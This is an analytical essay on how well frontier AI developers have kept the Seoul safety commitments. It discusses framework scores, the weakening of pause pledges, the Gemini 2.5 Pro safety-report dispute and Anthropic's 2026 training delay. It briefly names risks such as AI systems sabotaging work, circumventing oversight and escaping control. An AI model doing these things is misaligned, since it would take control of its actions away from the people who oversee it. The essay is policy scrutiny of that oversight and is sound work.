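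The disclosure argument for voluntary self-assessment is strongest where the details are dangerous. A full account of how a model helps with a pathogen could guide an attacker. Published test questions can also end up in training data, after which a model's score on them means little. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting biological test results into three tiers, with some made public, some shared with trusted experts and some kept private by companies. It also argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, and that very broad reporting rules would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones.

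These are good reasons to withhold some details from the public, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from a regulator. Under SB 53, companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and can disclose certain risk assessments confidentially. The Forum worries that tight deadlines may force companies to report incidents before they understand the cause, making the reports unreliable. A deadline would do less harm if companies could leave the cause open in their first report. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information from its own exchange with governments.

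Even if all four arguments are right, they show only that companies have useful knowledge and need room to revise their methods, not that companies should decide how much risk everyone else must bear. The Forum largely concedes this, writing in June 2025 that the final decision on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires "inclusive public discourse", diverse stakeholder input and appropriate governance structures.

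### Disagreement within the industry

Not all of the Forum's members have defended voluntary rules. In 2023 Microsoft supported requiring developers of highly capable models to get a license from a public authority. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create this kind of licensing regime in the United States (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, arguing that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It also endorsed the bill's monetary penalties for companies that break the commitments in their frameworks. OpenAI wanted to avoid separate state rules. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, it asked the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

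Developers of general-purpose AI can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Anthropic has since moved further from self-assessment. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Anthropic also opposes any federal law that would override state laws, unless the federal regime is at least as strict as the strongest measures in that proposal.

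Three of the Forum's founders are also planning a stronger industry body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the project on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes the failure to public opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia.

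The new body would define how companies should put their earlier voluntary commitments into practice, support outside testing before release and certify auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel firms. The planned body would have no government supervisor, and the companies have not announced what enforcement powers it would have. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the new body would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public concern.

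The White House has meanwhile become more demanding, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. Companies are also still making new voluntary pledges. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse described on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

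### Separate documents for legal compliance

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its compliance plan on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic also sets out tiers for rating a model's capabilities in these areas. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document.

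On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI keeps it separate from the Preparedness Framework because the company's own approach goes beyond current law in places, may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The governance framework has more specific definitions, and the severe harms it covers include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

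The threat of penalties probably gives companies another reason to separate the documents. A company that can be fined for breaking its legal framework has an incentive to include only promises it is sure it can keep, and to put more ambitious or experimental ones in a policy it can revise freely.

In the legal document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable unless further mitigations reduce the risk enough. It may approve continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable, which implies that it would otherwise withhold approval. But unlike paragraph IV, the rule does not explicitly require OpenAI to stop training. The document applies to OpenAI's released models, and to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 covers internal use more directly by requiring developers to give the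 state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

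## Whether the published frameworks keep the promise

### Twelve frameworks, twenty signatories

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that 16 companies had committed at Seoul to publish frameworks and that 12 major developers had done so. Both figures were correct, but together they wrongly suggest that three quarters of the original companies had published one. The 12 include Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments only in February 2025. Frameworks had been published by 10 of the original 16 companies (63 percent) and 12 of the eventual 20 (60 percent).

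METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

The companies that published frameworks were mostly on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, and Meta's is dated a week before the Paris summit. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, so no first version was more than about seven weeks late. But xAI's February document was a draft, and the company released the final version in August, six months after the deadline.

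Later evidence points to little change. Stelling and colleagues, writing in February 2026, list the same six companies without a framework. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no framework from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and urged Mistral to publish one.

Seven of the twelve companies that published frameworks are outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders in capability. Trailing the leaders therefore did not prevent companies from publishing, which weakens the defence that a company without a framework could offer, that it has no frontier model. Z.ai relies on Chinese regulation and government guidance, which may reduce the risks but does not fulfil a promise to publish a framework.

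### What outside graders found

In its December 2025 comparison, METR recorded which common elements each of the twelve frameworks contains.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
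| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |

METR found that only six frameworks had halting conditions for both development and deployment, as paragraph IV requires: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten theirs. METR records only whether an element is present, so a firm rule and a heavily qualified one count equally.

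Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, also tried to measure strength. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A company that writes that it "will" do something scores higher than one that writes that it "may consider" it. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, and Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, which was also the median. Cohere was last with 8.

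Companies often scored lowest on things that paragraph II seems to require. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10 percent for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. (Meta's illustrative refusal rates came later, in April 2026.) Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50 percent, on the commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short.

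These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so a company could keep every commitment and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues also graded what companies wrote rather than how well their processes work, and they acknowledge that reasonable graders might disagree. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Another grader, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, partly because it looked beyond the frameworks.

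The most useful figure may be 54 percent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies often defend thin frameworks by saying that the science is young, and Stelling and colleagues accept that this may explain some low scores. That is a reasonable defence for not estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but a poor one for lacking an internal audit or a senior risk officer, since banks and nuclear operators have long had both.

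Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index. In the category for safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the nine. The reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so it is hard to tell what separates a C from a C+. The Institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral party. On the promise to stop, the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which is easier to check than the grades.

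### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic once described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise already had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

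Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated to version 3.4 in July, separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will at least maintain its current protections, including filters on dangerous requests and access controls.

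The two lists differ more for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even state-backed groups could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, and test its models' alignment. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

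Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this "has not yet arisen". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

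An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary until it does.
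- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. A model that helped a well-funded group design a new pathogen would not trigger either promise to delay unless it also met this definition. The second promise also applies only if every relevant competitor is being careful. Since April, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not committed to doing so.

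In exchange, Anthropic offers more disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". It must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report if Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

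Outside review is compulsory in fewer cases than readers of Anthropic's Transparency Hub might think. The policy requires it when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This check provides direct evidence of adherence but excludes "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it even if following the procedures led to a bad decision.

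Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, at first disliked the new version. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

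They became more positive after studying the new policy, because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is a good argument for the new policy over the old one, but it gives less support to the claim that Anthropic has fulfilled the Seoul commitments, because admitting that a promise is too burdensome is different from keeping it.

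### Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still has a rule on when to stop, but the test is less definite than in the first version, which tied release and further development to a model's score after mitigation. OpenAI may now release a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until they are in place.

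By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI does not say what probability of such harm is acceptable, so "sufficiently" is a matter of judgement. The company's leadership can make that judgement without its Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse the decision. The framework also lets OpenAI relax safeguards in response to a rival's release, under the conditions described earlier. It no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI had listed among its risks two months before.

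Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a similar allowance for competitors' conduct. Stelling and colleagues found that it also replaced some precise wording. A threshold for AI research used to give doubling the pace of progress as an example, but now refers only to "substantially accelerating" it. The new version also replaced the names of three internal review councils with an "appropriate governance function".

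xAI's changes are harder to defend. The February 2025 draft had specific capability thresholds, which the final version in August removed. In July, between the two, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may simplify its public documents while strengthening its internal practice. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

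### Whether the Seoul text allows a weaker promise to stop

The commitments let companies' approaches evolve if the companies publish updates and give reasons. Anthropic did both, in much more detail than xAI. That would be enough if the clause is read broadly, but on the narrower and more natural reading, it only lets companies find better ways of meeting paragraph IV, such as new tests or different safeguards.

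A company has a better defence if it changes its thresholds instead. Paragraph II lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could count only the risk its model adds to what already exists. A dangerous model that added little risk would then stay under the limit, and paragraph IV would not require a pause. The clauses on competitors in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks come close to this. The problem with this approach is the "risk creep" that the Forum itself described, in which every company stays within its limit while the total risk keeps rising.

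Anthropic's policy does not fit this defence well. In it, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small, but allows itself to continue anyway. This is more candid than moving the threshold, but it makes the conflict with paragraph IV clearer. Anthropic does not mention the Seoul commitments in the policy, so it has not said how it reconciles the policy with them.

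### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-documented complaint about adherence concerns Google. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, free to everyone without a safety report. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that critics considered this a breach of Google's promises. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow at the full launch.

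A short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, appeared on 16 April. On 28 April Google added more detailed results and mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. In July a member of Parliament asked whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The technology minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", but did not say whether Google had complied (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google*, 2025).

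On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of failing to honour the commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, cites paragraph VIII, which commits companies to explaining how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. The signatories asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for safety reports, and say which outsiders tested each model and when.

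Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The company added that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). But it told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

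Google has a fair answer on paragraph I, since it says it tested the model before release and the paragraph asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Even PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* alleges only that Google violated the spirit of that paragraph. Paragraph VIII is harder for Google to answer. It sets no deadline and does not explicitly require companies to name the outside parties involved, so Google's August statement may satisfy the wording. But the public learned of AISI's part five months after the release, and only after Google had left journalists' direct questions unanswered. An explanation that late is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a new model.

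Other companies have had similar lapses. OpenAI published its safety report for deep research 22 days after releasing the tool, though it said it had tested the tool rigorously beforehand. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model" because its other models were stronger. That argument fits the Seoul definition of frontier AI. xAI had no such defense for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, because it had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results.

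### Anthropic's delay

These disputes are all about disclosure, which outsiders can observe. It is harder to know whether a company would hold back a dangerous model, because few have publicly done anything of the kind. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic is using the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

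Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came as criticism from the AI safety community was growing, and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors will not always punish a company for slowing down.

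Amodei said the delay was meant to hold Anthropic to a "higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident had prompted it. The delay shows that Anthropic will give something up for safety when its policy does not force it to. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if its safeguards failed and a rival was about to overtake it, since the delay is short and has a planned end. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

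*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei, in the same essay, called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. He also proposed placing independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. These evaluators could see whether a company had crossed one of its own thresholds and what it did next, which the parliamentarians and the graders could not check.
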